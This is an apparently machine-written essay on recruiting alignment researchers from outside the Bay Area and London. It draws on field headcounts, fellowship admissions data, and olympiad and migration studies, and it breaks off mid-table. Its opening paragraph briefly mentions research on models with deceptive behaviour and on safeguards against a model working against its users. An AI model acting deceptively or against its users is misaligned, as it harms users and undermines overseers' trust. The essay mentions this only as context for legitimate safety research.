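# Finding Alignment Research Talent Outside the Usual Countries and Universities

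## Where alignment researchers are and how people enter the field

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some researchers study the inner workings of trained models to learn how they arrive at their answers, which is called interpretability. Others test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users. In one project, for example, research fellows at the AI company Anthropic had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student acquired the preference, but only when both models came from the same base model.

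Most alignment research is experimental and requires programming, machine learning and careful design of experiments. A smaller theoretical branch relies on mathematics. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they need. Teichman concluded that the hardest skill to develop, and perhaps the most important, is "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Interviewees also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI agents take it over.

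### How many people work in the field

The available counts cover "AI safety", a wider label that includes alignment research, AI security and model testing, as well as non-technical work in policy and advocacy. In 2017, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The latest count, from September 2025, is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to the figures since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year.

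McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The resulting total is probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list omitted several Chinese groups. The researcher also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and McAleese agreed. However, including staff at MATS and at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, inflates the technical total somewhat, because both organisations mainly train and host other people.

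Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on AI safety might still fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests the total is in the hundreds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce McAleese counted a year earlier. Unless the field has grown a great deal since then, most of these fellows will not find a full-time post in it.

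### Where they work

McAleese's technical list, sorted by head office, shows roughly where researchers work. Ten organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the model-testing group METR, account for about 200 of the 604 active technical staff. Five in London account for about 120, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Together, the two hubs account for more than half of the people counted, although some of these organisations also have staff in other cities. Kairos (2026), which supports student groups and runs training programmes, treats Washington, Boston and New York as further hubs when it sets salaries. The list has no organisation recognisably based in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. At least one exists, AI Safety South Africa, so McAleese's search method may partly explain the absence.

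Publication records are a broader source. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to identify safety-related articles in a very large collection of academic papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports roughly 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. American organisations had authors on 30% of them, European organisations on 18% and Chinese organisations on 12%. Among the most-cited 10% of each year's articles, the American share was 44%, the Chinese share 18% and the European share 17%. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States.

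These shares cover much more than alignment research. ETO counts about 75 articles for every technical worker on McAleese's list, and the topics it highlighted in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The earlier edition, which covered 2017 to 2022, put the American share at 40%. The two periods share five years, so the drop to 30% probably reflects changes in the data more than any movement of research out of the United States. ETO has since extended its data to 2024, but *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new country shares for safety.

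All of these figures record where people work, so a researcher who grew up in Dhaka and took a job at Stanford counts as American. To show who enters the field, fellowships would need to publish totals by nationality, home country and university, and none appears to do so. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes the largest dataset on fellowship alumni, Christopher Clay's, which covers 647 people from nine programmes. Clay has published no breakdown by country or university. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) covers degrees and student status but not nationality or residence. Some of the biographies in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* name a university, but the page gives no totals.

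A small programme in Cape Town is an exception. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, its ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, and the programme accepted about one applicant in a hundred. Clay worked from LinkedIn profiles, which usually list a person's universities, and will share the raw data on request, so someone could fill part of the gap in the data without much effort. The claim that the field overlooks people from most of the world may well be right, but for now it rests on where the field's institutions are, and nobody has measured it directly.

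### The usual way in

People reach alignment research by many paths, but a common one has five steps: first contact with the subject, a course, a mentored project, a fellowship and a job.

First contact often comes from a friend, a book or a student society. Asya Bergal, who works on grants for training and recruitment at the funder Coefficient Giving, collected several accounts of how people entered the field in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard, and began meeting weekly with seven to ten other students to discuss the subject. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university.

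Newcomers next take a course, such as a reading group on campus or an online class like those of BlueDot Impact. People who want technical jobs often add a machine learning bootcamp. Wu attended one on interpretability run by Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. Newcomers then try a small research project under a mentor. Wu did this as an intern at Redwood, and many others do it through a part-time online programme such as SPAR.

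A fellowship is a funded or supervised programme, lasting weeks or months, in which a newcomer does a research project. MATS, which 80,000 Hours traces to a part-time project by Stanford students, has more alumni in Clay's dataset than any other programme. It pairs each fellow with a mentor, often from a leading AI company or a safety non-profit. MATS (2026) scheduled ten weeks for its autumn 2026 programme, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows received $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS considers remote participation case by case and only for exceptional candidates. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS has let people do remotely.

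Other fellowships are based in the same places. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* runs for five months, in person, in Berkeley. OpenAI offers its safety fellows desks in the same building, but they can also work remotely.

For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 of them, or 5.7%, received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). A language model scored the applications against a rubric, and mentors then chose among the 804 people who passed this screen. On the experimental track, by far the most popular, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of the technical score, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 when an applicant's experience was far from the mentor's area. An applicant with an excellent record in pure mathematics but none in machine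 learning would therefore start at a disadvantage, which matters for any plan to find researchers through mathematics competitions.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review argues that programmes probably lose some of their best candidates for fairly random reasons, because they receive so many applications and have so little time for each. Other candidates drop out because of where they live or because they cannot get a visa. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions this group but does not estimate its size.

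The five steps describe what many people do, but few programmes require all of them. In Clay's data, only 12.4% of fellows, and 15.1% of those at MATS, had done another fellowship beforehand. The true figures are probably higher, because people often leave less selective programmes off their LinkedIn profiles. Still, many fellows seem to arrive without following the usual sequence.

The last step is getting a job, which depends heavily on personal acquaintance. Employers have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they try hard to avoid bad hires and choose people who need little supervision. Teichman found that they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from someone whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship provides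 a reference that employers do trust. When MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A capable student in Lagos can learn much of the skill alone, but can't get the connections or the reference that way.

### Why a few campuses supply so many people

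The best-known evidence on what brings people into the field is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Its staff asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% of respondents named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Twelve percent named conferences of the effective altruism movement, which promotes careers and donations that do the most good, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk. MATS and the main online introductory course were each named by about 2%.

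Bergal acknowledges the survey's faults. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew who was asking, and may have thought first of programmes that Coefficient Giving paid for. Their answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before many of today's fellowships had grown and before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. Only some respondents did technical research. The survey reached people who were already in the field or close to it, so it cannot show who else would have entered if someone had approached them. The figures are good evidence that university groups mattered to many people now in the field, but weak evidence of how much the groups matter today compared with other influences.

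Entry through university groups favours a few campuses, because students can join a group only where earlier students cared enough to start one. The stories in Bergal's collection often feature Harvard, Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford. Bergal chose them by hand and warns that they are not representative, but they show how an established group helps its members. Older students at Harvard pressed Wu to apply for programmes. Adam Kaufman, another Harvard student, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat for student groups, went on to do MATS at Redwood and now works there. Members who find jobs in the field can then advise and recommend later students, which adds to the group's advantage.

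Funders and organisers can weaken or strengthen this pattern. Kairos has expanded its support from 15 group organisers per semester to more than 100, and works with organisers worldwide. It also plans to do more to start groups at "top universities", which would widen access within a fairly narrow set of institutions. Online writing can interest people in the field wherever they are. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, found the subject online at 14. Nanda later attended a summer programme and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. In most of these stories, it took contact with other people to turn an interest into a job.

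### Counterfactual effects and selection effects

Nearly all the evidence on bringing people into research has two problems. The first is uncertainty about a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who came through BlueDot Impact now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If each of them had a 90% chance of ending up in such a job without BlueDot, the programme's counterfactual effect would be about 100 careers, or 10% of the total. 80,000 Hours uses that 10% as a deliberately modest assumption, and the real number could be higher or lower.

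The other problem is the selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what happened to them afterwards. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as suitable for an offer or the waiting list, against 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who came close the first time are more likely to apply again than those who had little chance, so returning applicants would look stronger even if they had learned nothing in between.

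Both problems affect the claim, often used to argue for fellowships, that about 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety. MATS reports this figure for its own alumni, and Clay reached a similar one across the nine programmes. Clay's sample contains only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay judged quickly and by eye who counted as working in safety. More importantly, fellowships choose a small fraction of their applicants, partly for commitment to the field, and many of those people might have entered it anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A reasonable start would be to follow up the people on MATS's 63-person waiting list for summer 2026 who never got in.

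Four interventions could reach people whom the usual route misses. Scholarships and help with migration bring talented people to the hubs. Targeted outreach means approaching students who have already shown talent, for example by winning an olympiad medal, instead of waiting for them to apply. Remote training and mentorship provide online courses and research supervision to people who don't move. Local institutions, such as research groups and fellowships in countries that now have few, would let people build a career at home. The contrary view is that the field should stay concentrated in its hubs, because good supervision is scarce and research goes better when people work in person.

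## What olympiad records show about talent lost by birthplace

All four interventions are based on the assumption that able people outside the usual countries are failing to become researchers. Nobody appears to have tested this for alignment research, but the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule have tested it for mathematics, using records of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary school students. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), they found that contestants from poor countries were much less likely to become mathematicians than contestants with the same score from rich countries.

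### How the IMO works

Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. National federations choose them, normally through several rounds of regional and national competitions. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems in geometry, number theory, algebra or combinatorics. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. About half of the contestants win medals, with roughly two silvers and three bronzes for every gold. The medal thresholds vary from year to year, and in 2000 they were 30 points for gold, 21 for silver and 11 for bronze.

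The problems need no university mathematics, but the hardest can defeat professionals. In 1988, contestants had to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b² exactly, the quotient is always a perfect square. Eleven contestants gave perfect solutions. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier and longer version of the study, repeats a story that four of Australia's leading number theorists spent six hours on this problem without solving it.

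The IMO is useful to economists because everyone sits the same exam. School grades in Vietnam and Canada measure different things, and there is no agreed way to convert scores between most national exams. At the IMO, a Vietnamese and a Canadian student who both score 25 points in the same year have done equally well on the same problems under the same marking. Some years are harder than others, so Agarwal and Gaule compared people only with others from the same year. They use "talent" to mean what the score measures, which is problem-solving ability in the late teens, and they take no position on how much of it is innate or comes from practice.

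### Following 4,710 contestants

The sample contains all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About half represented high-income countries, by the World Bank's classification for 2000. Low-income countries supplied 11%, lower-middle-income countries 23% and upper-middle-income countries 18%. The low-income group then included India and Vietnam, which have since moved up.

Agarwal and Gaule searched the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of doctorates, and MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index of mathematical papers, for each contestant's doctorate and their publications and citations up to 2015. They also noted who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is an honour in the field, and who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. About 22% of the contestants had a doctorate in mathematics, 1% had spoken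 at the congress and 0.2% had a Fields Medal.

Before comparing countries, "Invisible Geniuses" tests whether IMO scores predict later achievement in mathematics. Each extra point was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate and with 2.6% more publications. Points on the hardest problems predicted more than points on the easy ones. Among people with mathematics doctorates, IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. However, according to the paper's 2018 version, the score alone accounts for only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. It therefore predicts how a group of high scorers will do on average much better than how any one of them will do.

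The comparison across countries uses a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors to an outcome:

outcome = (effect of one point × IMO score) + (gap for the country's income group) + (effect of the year) + (everything else)

The gap for every other income group is the average difference between its contestants and contestants from high-income countries who had the same score in the same year.

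| Income group in 2000 | Doctorate in mathematics | Doctorate from a top-ten department | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | 4.0 points lower | 2.5 points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10.1 points lower | 2.2 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Low | 15.2 points lower | 3.1 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |

The figures people usually quote, 34% and 56%, are less exact than they seem. Many contestants published nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule took the logarithm of publications plus one. Their coefficient of −0.337 means that "publications plus one" is about 29% lower. That is a loss of about 29% for a mathematician with fifty papers, but more than half for someone with a single paper. The doctorate figures are easier to interpret because they are simple shares of people.

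The 15-point gap in doctorates has a reported margin of error of about three points either way. That margin is probably too narrow, because it treats contestants as independent even though teammates share a school system and a set of universities. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain with a wider margin.

### Two students with the same score

Suppose two students each scored 25 points in the same year, one for Canada and one for India. Contestants from high-income countries scored 15.8 on average, and 26.3% of them earned a doctorate in mathematics. The Canadian scored about nine points above that average, and each point adds 1.1 percentage points, so the Canadian's estimated chance of a doctorate is about 36%. The chance is 15 percentage points lower for a contestant from a low-income country with the same score, so the Indian student's is about 21%. The Indian student would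 have needed about 14 more points, or 39 out of 42, to match the Canadian's chance. These estimates are based on averages for groups of countries, and India may have done better or worse than its group.

In the 2018 version, Agarwal and Gaulé found that the gap between contestants from high-income and low-income countries widens as scores rise. They estimate that a contestant with 10 points had roughly a 19% chance of earning a mathematics doctorate if the country was high-income and 7% if it was low-income. At 30 points the chances were about 43% and 25%. The number missing from mathematics therefore rises from about 12 to 18 per hundred contestants, but at the higher score they are a smaller proportion of those who would have earned doctorates. The gap in publications also grows with the score. For lower-middle-income countries there is little sign of either pattern.

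The relationship with national income is less smooth than the table suggests. Among contestants sorted into ten groups by their country's income per head, the share who earned doctorates was 8 to 13 percentage points lower in the three poorest groups than in the richest. In the next three groups, the share was about the same as in the richest or slightly higher, and two of the remaining three groups were also ahead of the richest. Something other than income must matter too, perhaps the strength of a country's mathematical tradition.

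The gap in doctorates between contestants from low-income and high-income countries narrowed from about 24 percentage points for those who competed in the 1980s to 13 for those who competed in the 1990s. Over the same period, contestants from upper-middle-income countries went from slightly ahead of those from high-income countries to about seven points behind. The gap among gold medallists did not shrink, but few of them came from low-income countries in any five-year period, so that result could easily be chance. Even the youngest people in the study are now about 40, so we can't assume that the same gap holds for a student who wins a medal in 2026 and grew up with free lectures and online forums.

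### Where people drop out

Most of the loss seems to happen before or at the doctorate. Among the roughly 1,000 contestants who completed a doctorate in mathematics, those from low-income countries published somewhat less, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. It disappeared when contestants were compared only with others who had competed in the same year and then attended the same graduate school. That comparison covers 594 people and is too imprecise to rule out a substantial gap.

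The shortfall is in doctorates taken at home, which contestants from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were about 14 or 15 percentage points less likely to earn than those from high-income countries. Contestants from low-income countries were about as likely as those from high-income countries to take a doctorate abroad, and those from lower-middle-income countries were nearly four points more likely. Some of the shortfall reflects how much mathematics the country produces. Adjusting for the number of mathematical papers published there reduced the gap in all doctorates between low-income and high-income countries from 15 points to 11.

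A government or funder could respond to this by paying for more people to study abroad or by building better departments where they live. Later work by the same economists found that medallists who moved to the United States were more productive, but the 2020 study does not show which remedy would achieve more for the same money. The study also says that it cannot identify exactly why people from developing countries drop out.

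It is harder to establish what people do instead. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the current jobs of all 2,272 medallists in the sample. Medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to work in academic mathematics than medallists with the same score from high-income countries. They were no more likely to be academics in another subject, and only slightly more likely to have an industry job visible online, though that difference could be due to chance. Medallists from upper-middle-income countries were as likely as those from high-income countries to be academic mathematicians, and eight percentage points more likely to be academics in other fields.

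In the 2018 version, medallists from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were about nine percentage points more likely to have no online profile. The word "invisible" in the study's title refers to these people. However, 46% of all medallists had no profile, including many from rich countries. Some of them may be doing excellent work at a bank, a software company or a ministry that doesn't publish staff biographies.

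### Olympiad medallists among prize winners

Agarwal and Gaule later studied the olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology with Yuyan Jiang of the University of Cambridge. They collected results from 1959 to 2022, covering 37,244 people from 141 countries, and matched the names to lists of scientific prize winners. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that olympiad medallists, who number about 1,000 a year, win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Medallists win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in every 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize, 60 times the rate for alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

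These figures are well above those in the November 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024). The draft put the share of prizes at 5%, the advantage over top universities at ten times, and the proportion of IMO gold medallists with a prize at about one in 50. The later abstract doesn't explain the change, but its list of prizes may be shorter, since the draft counted 126 "major" awards and the abstract refers to the "most prestigious" ones. A shorter list could double the medallists' share if they do especially well at winning the hardest prizes. But it could not raise the proportion of gold medallists who have won a prize, so something else must also have changed, such as the years or groups of students counted.

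The comparison with universities probably overstates the medallists' advantage. The university figures in the draft cover all undergraduates, including those who studied subjects such as law or literature, which don't lead to science prizes. They also include students who enrolled as late as 2009, while the olympiad figures stop at people who competed in 2003 and so had longer to win a prize. Caltech is a fairer comparison because nearly all its students take science or engineering. One in 862 of its alumni had won a prize, against one in 56 IMO gold medallists, so the medallists' rate was still about 15 times as high.

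Some olympiads predict later prizes much better than others. In the draft, former IMO contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to former olympiad contestants, including some outside mathematics. Informatics came next. One prize winner had competed in the chemistry olympiad and none in the biology olympiad. Possible reasons for the IMO's lead include the kind of problem it sets and the larger number of students who enter mathematics contests, which need only pen and paper.

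The draft also compares doctorate rates by birthplace, using the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads held in 2000. The share with a doctorate in any subject was 64% for high-income countries, 59% for upper-middle-income countries, and 53% for low-income and lower-middle-income countries together. With 500 people in three groups, chance could account for part of the difference. Still, the 11-point gap between the top and bottom groups is about what the earlier study would predict for mathematics alone, so there is no sign here that people from poorer countries had taken doctorates in other subjects instead.

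The 53% matters as much as the gap. Even in the poorest group, that share of top scorers became qualified researchers with no special programme to help them, while only about 0.08% of Indians have a doctorate. A scheme that offered such students a route into research would therefore spend much of its money on people who would have become researchers anyway, and would change the outcome only for the rest.

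### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

Using the birthplace gap to estimate lost talent assumes that two students with the same score had the same potential, which may not hold if their training differed. A student in a poor country who scored 25 points with little coaching was probably more able than a well-coached student with the same score, and the estimate would then be too low. But a poor country might also train a few students very hard, because a medal is worth more there as a way into a good university. Their scores would then overstate their ability, and the estimate would be too high.

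Agarwal and Gaulé had no direct data on training, so they looked at who had competed before. About a quarter of all contestants had been to an earlier IMO, which usually means another round of training camps. The share was 16 percentage points lower among contestants from low-income countries than among those from high-income countries with the same score. This suggests that they had less training, and that the real gap is wider. But how often someone competed does not show how hard they worked beforehand, and a student in a country with fierce selection may not make the team a second time for that reason alone.

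Differences in ambition are harder to account for than differences in training. Students in poorer countries may enter olympiads mainly to get into a good university and then a well-paid job, with no wish to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule raise this possibility and cannot rule it out. A medallist in Hanoi who chooses software over a badly paid lectureship is responding sensibly to local wages, and whether that counts as lost talent depends on what the person would have chosen with better options. Offering medallists funded research would test this directly, since those who never wanted to do research would turn it down.

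### Whether olympiads cause success

A score can predict a career without causing it. But a medal might help a student get into a good university or encourage them to stay in mathematics, in which case medallists would do well partly because they won.

Comparing contestants just above and just below a medal threshold tests whether medals themselves launch careers, because the two groups performed almost equally well. In 2000, for example, 30 points won gold and 29 won silver. Agarwal and Gaulé pooled the gold, silver and bronze thresholds across all 20 years and found that contestants just above a threshold did not do noticeably better in their careers than those just below it. Reaching the better medal raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Honourable mentions, which go to contestants who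 solve one problem perfectly but miss a medal, had no detectable effect either.

So the colour of the medal matters little. But comparing contestants on either side of a threshold can't show the effect of what they have in common, such as years of practice, training camps and friendships with other strong students. Any of these could make someone a better researcher. Whether they do hardly matters to a funder who uses scores only to predict talent, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to pay for olympiad training in the hope of producing researchers.

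Agarwal and Gaule also have a stake in the answer. They founded the Global Talent Fund, which supports olympiad students and published the 2025 paper. The 2020 study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and its main finding does not depend on olympiads benefiting anyone.

### Talent that never reaches an olympiad

All these results concern people whose talent had already been noticed. IMO contestants have had a teacher or parent who saw their ability, a national competition to enter, and a federation able to send a team. Agarwal and Gaule therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the disadvantage of coming from a poor country.

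The losses at this earlier stage may be much larger. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of IMO contestants and 64% of gold medallists in the sample. Per head, they won about ten times as many gold medals as the rest of the world. Part of this gap comes from the limit of six students per team, which gives India and China no more places than Luxembourg. But the limit does not explain Africa's record. *The Talent Equation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2025) counts three gold medallists from the whole continent, against 86 from Romania. When Agarwal and Gaule published their 2020 study, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team.

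A country's IMO results can change faster than its children's ability could. India came 52nd in 2017 and fourth in 2024. Brazil's national olympiad for public schools reaches about 18 million students, so a gifted child there has at least a chance of being noticed. The economist Calaway found that teachers who run school mathematics clubs and competitions cause more of their students to win honours and enter selective universities. Calaway also concluded that many exceptional students have no such teacher, and that modest spending could reach them.

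Olympiads also miss talented people in countries with excellent training. Two of the four Fields Medals in 2026 went to mathematicians from China, Deng Yu and Wang Hong. Deng won an IMO gold medal. Wang entered mathematics contests at school but never reached the national winter camp, according to *从AI前沿到数学之巅 广东何以成为拔尖人才沃土？* (何, 2026), a newspaper profile of the two. Wang entered Peking University through the ordinary entrance exam to study earth and space sciences, then switched to mathematics in the second year. A search limited to olympiad medalists would have missed Wang. It would also miss most talented girls, since women have made up no more than about a tenth of IMO contestants.

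### What carries over to alignment research

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced mathematics at the rate of those from high-income countries, all the contestants together would have published about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. Multiplying each group's gap in doctorates by its share of the sample gives about 220 extra mathematicians over 20 years, or 11 a year, beyond the roughly 1,000 who earned a doctorate. The contest has grown, so the number might be higher today, but only a fraction of these people would choose alignment research, far fewer than the thousands who already apply to fellowships. The argument for seeking them out has to be that some would be exceptionally good, which depends partly on whether skill at olympiad problems is useful in alignment work.

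The studies' measures of success also fit alignment research badly. MathSciNet indexes mathematics, so a medallist who moved into machine learning and published only in that field would look much like one who gave up research. Agarwal and colleagues point out that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads. All three have worked mainly in software and AI. Some of the talent that mathematics lost may have gone to technology companies, from which it is relatively easy to move into alignment. The gap in mathematics doctorates could therefore overstate how many able people are out of reach for alignment research.

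The gap by birthplace may well be larger in alignment research than the 15 percentage points in mathematics, although nobody has measured it. Mathematics has university departments in almost every country, and its main tools are cheap. Alignment research has few employers outside its hubs and often needs expensive computing, and hiring is largely through personal acquaintance.

At least one medallist seems to have met such a barrier on the way into AI safety. The Straits Times' *How to spot a genius* (2025) describes Ervin Macic, a 19-year-old from Bosnia who had won two IMO medals, done some AI research and hoped to join an AI lab to make the technology safe. Macic could not take up a place at Oxford because the fees, £60,000 a year, were five times the family's annual income. Macic enrolled at the University of Sarajevo instead and took programming exams there on a decades-old IBM computer.

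## Moving talented people to the hubs: migration and scholarships

For someone in Macic's position, the obvious remedy is to pay for the move. A good research centre takes decades to build, while a scholarship and a visa can bring someone to an existing one within a year or so.

### What people gain by moving

A newcomer who moves to the Bay Area or London can get regular criticism from an experienced researcher and learn research taste by watching how that person chooses problems. They also meet employers in person, along with other newcomers, some of whom become collaborators. A job there usually provides a salary and computing resources.

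Kahn and MacGarvie (2008), in *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, describe further advantages of leading universities, such as lighter teaching loads, better access to journal editors and stronger pressure to publish. They also point out that early success in science tends to bring later success. A few early years in a weak department could therefore hold back a whole career.

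Many of the most successful scientists moved to another country. Migrants to the United States won 21% of the Nobel prizes in science between 2001 and 2019, and 33% of the Fields Medals between 1990 and 2018. Migrants to other countries won a further 11% of the Nobel prizes and 30% of the Fields Medals. These figures are based on where the winners worked when they received the prize, so they include people who moved after doing the work that won it. They also leave out everyone who moved and achieved little.

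### Olympiad medallists who moved and those who stayed

A better test follows people from before they moved, as Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues did with IMO medallists in *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023). Their earlier working paper, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021), explains the method in more detail.

The sample is the 2,272 people who won IMO medals between 1981 and 2000. The team searched Google, LinkedIn and similar sources for where each medallist worked in 2016, and counted anyone working outside the country they had represented as a migrant. They measured output by mathematics papers, weighted by citations up to 2017, and by invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Their regression was like the one in the study of birthplace but also adjusted for home country,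 so it roughly compares medallists who left with those who stayed, among people with the same score, year and country.

The regression for papers predicts the logarithm of output. Its estimate for migrants to the United States is 1.653, which means they produced 5.2 times (e^1.653) as many papers as those who stayed.

| Where medallists worked in 2016 | Citation-weighted papers, relative to those who stayed | Chance of speaking at the congress (0.8% for those who stayed) |
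|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2 times as much | 5.2 points higher |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 times as much | 0.7 points higher, could be chance |
| Other countries | 3.2 times as much | 1.0 point higher, could be chance |

In the study, migrants to the United States produced about 1.6 times as many citation-weighted papers as migrants to other countries, and about 1.9 times as many as migrants to Britain, though the margins of error are wide. The comparison with Britain matters for alignment research because one of the field's two main hubs is London. The study is best known for the claim that migrants to the United States are "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries", but the sixfold figure is for congress invitations and compares these migrants with medallists who stayed at home.

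The published study attributes most of the American advantage to academics there being more productive, and a smaller part to more people becoming academics. Agarwal and Gaule (2021) had earlier given both as causes in a summary of the working paper.

A gap in the data probably exaggerates the gains from moving. Agarwal and colleagues found a job and location for only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. Active mathematicians are easy to find online, so the missing 45% probably include few of them. The study would count an emigrant who went into business and could not be found as an unproductive person who stayed at home.

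To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose the team found a quarter of all medallists working abroad (a made-up figure). The missing people would then make up 60% of those counted as stayers. If none of the missing had published anything, the stayers with a known location would have averaged 2.5 times as much as everyone counted as a stayer, and the American advantage over them would be about two to one. The right correction is probably smaller, because many of the missing people really did stay at home and give up mathematics.

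### What stops people from moving

In June 2019 the same team surveyed IMO participants, mostly from the previous ten years. National olympiad organisers passed on the questionnaire, and 610 people from 76 countries gave usable answers. For comparison, 5,666 people competed between 2009 and 2018. Respondents were slightly more likely than other participants to have a medal, and South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa were underrepresented.

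Among respondents from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study for their first degree in the United States, and 25% did. For Britain, the figures were 15% and 6%. While 11% wanted to study at home, 51% did. The question asked where people would study if they could go anywhere in the world, so some of the gap comes from people whose preferred university would not have admitted them.

Money seems to explain much of the rest. Of respondents from developing countries, 56% said financial help was very or extremely important in choosing a university. When asked why they had not applied to American universities, 57% named tuition or living costs as a very important reason. Only 11 to 15% of respondents, whether from rich or poor countries, said the same about the immigration climate.

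The team also asked respondents to choose between hypothetical offers of an unfunded place at a higher-ranked university, such as Cambridge or Stanford, and a funded place at a lower-ranked one, such as Manchester or Boston University. Respondents chose the funded place 54% of the time, and those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to choose it than those from rich ones. The difference was about 33 points among medallists and 20 points among everyone else.

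The working paper also reports that people from developing countries chose the funded place 81% of the time. That is consistent with a 27-point difference and an overall average of 54% only if almost nobody in the survey came from a developing country. Other figures in the survey suggest that a little under half of respondents did, in which case they would have chosen the funded place closer to 70% of the time. Either way, most of them would accept a less prestigious university to avoid the cost, so a scholarship could change where they go.

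### How the 42% estimate works

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so. They combined the survey with the results for medallists:

| Group | Share now | Share if everyone who wished to study in the US did | Assumed output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 67% | 48% | 1 |
| Move to the United States | 15% | 41% | 4.2 |
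| Move elsewhere | 19% | 11% | 2.2 |

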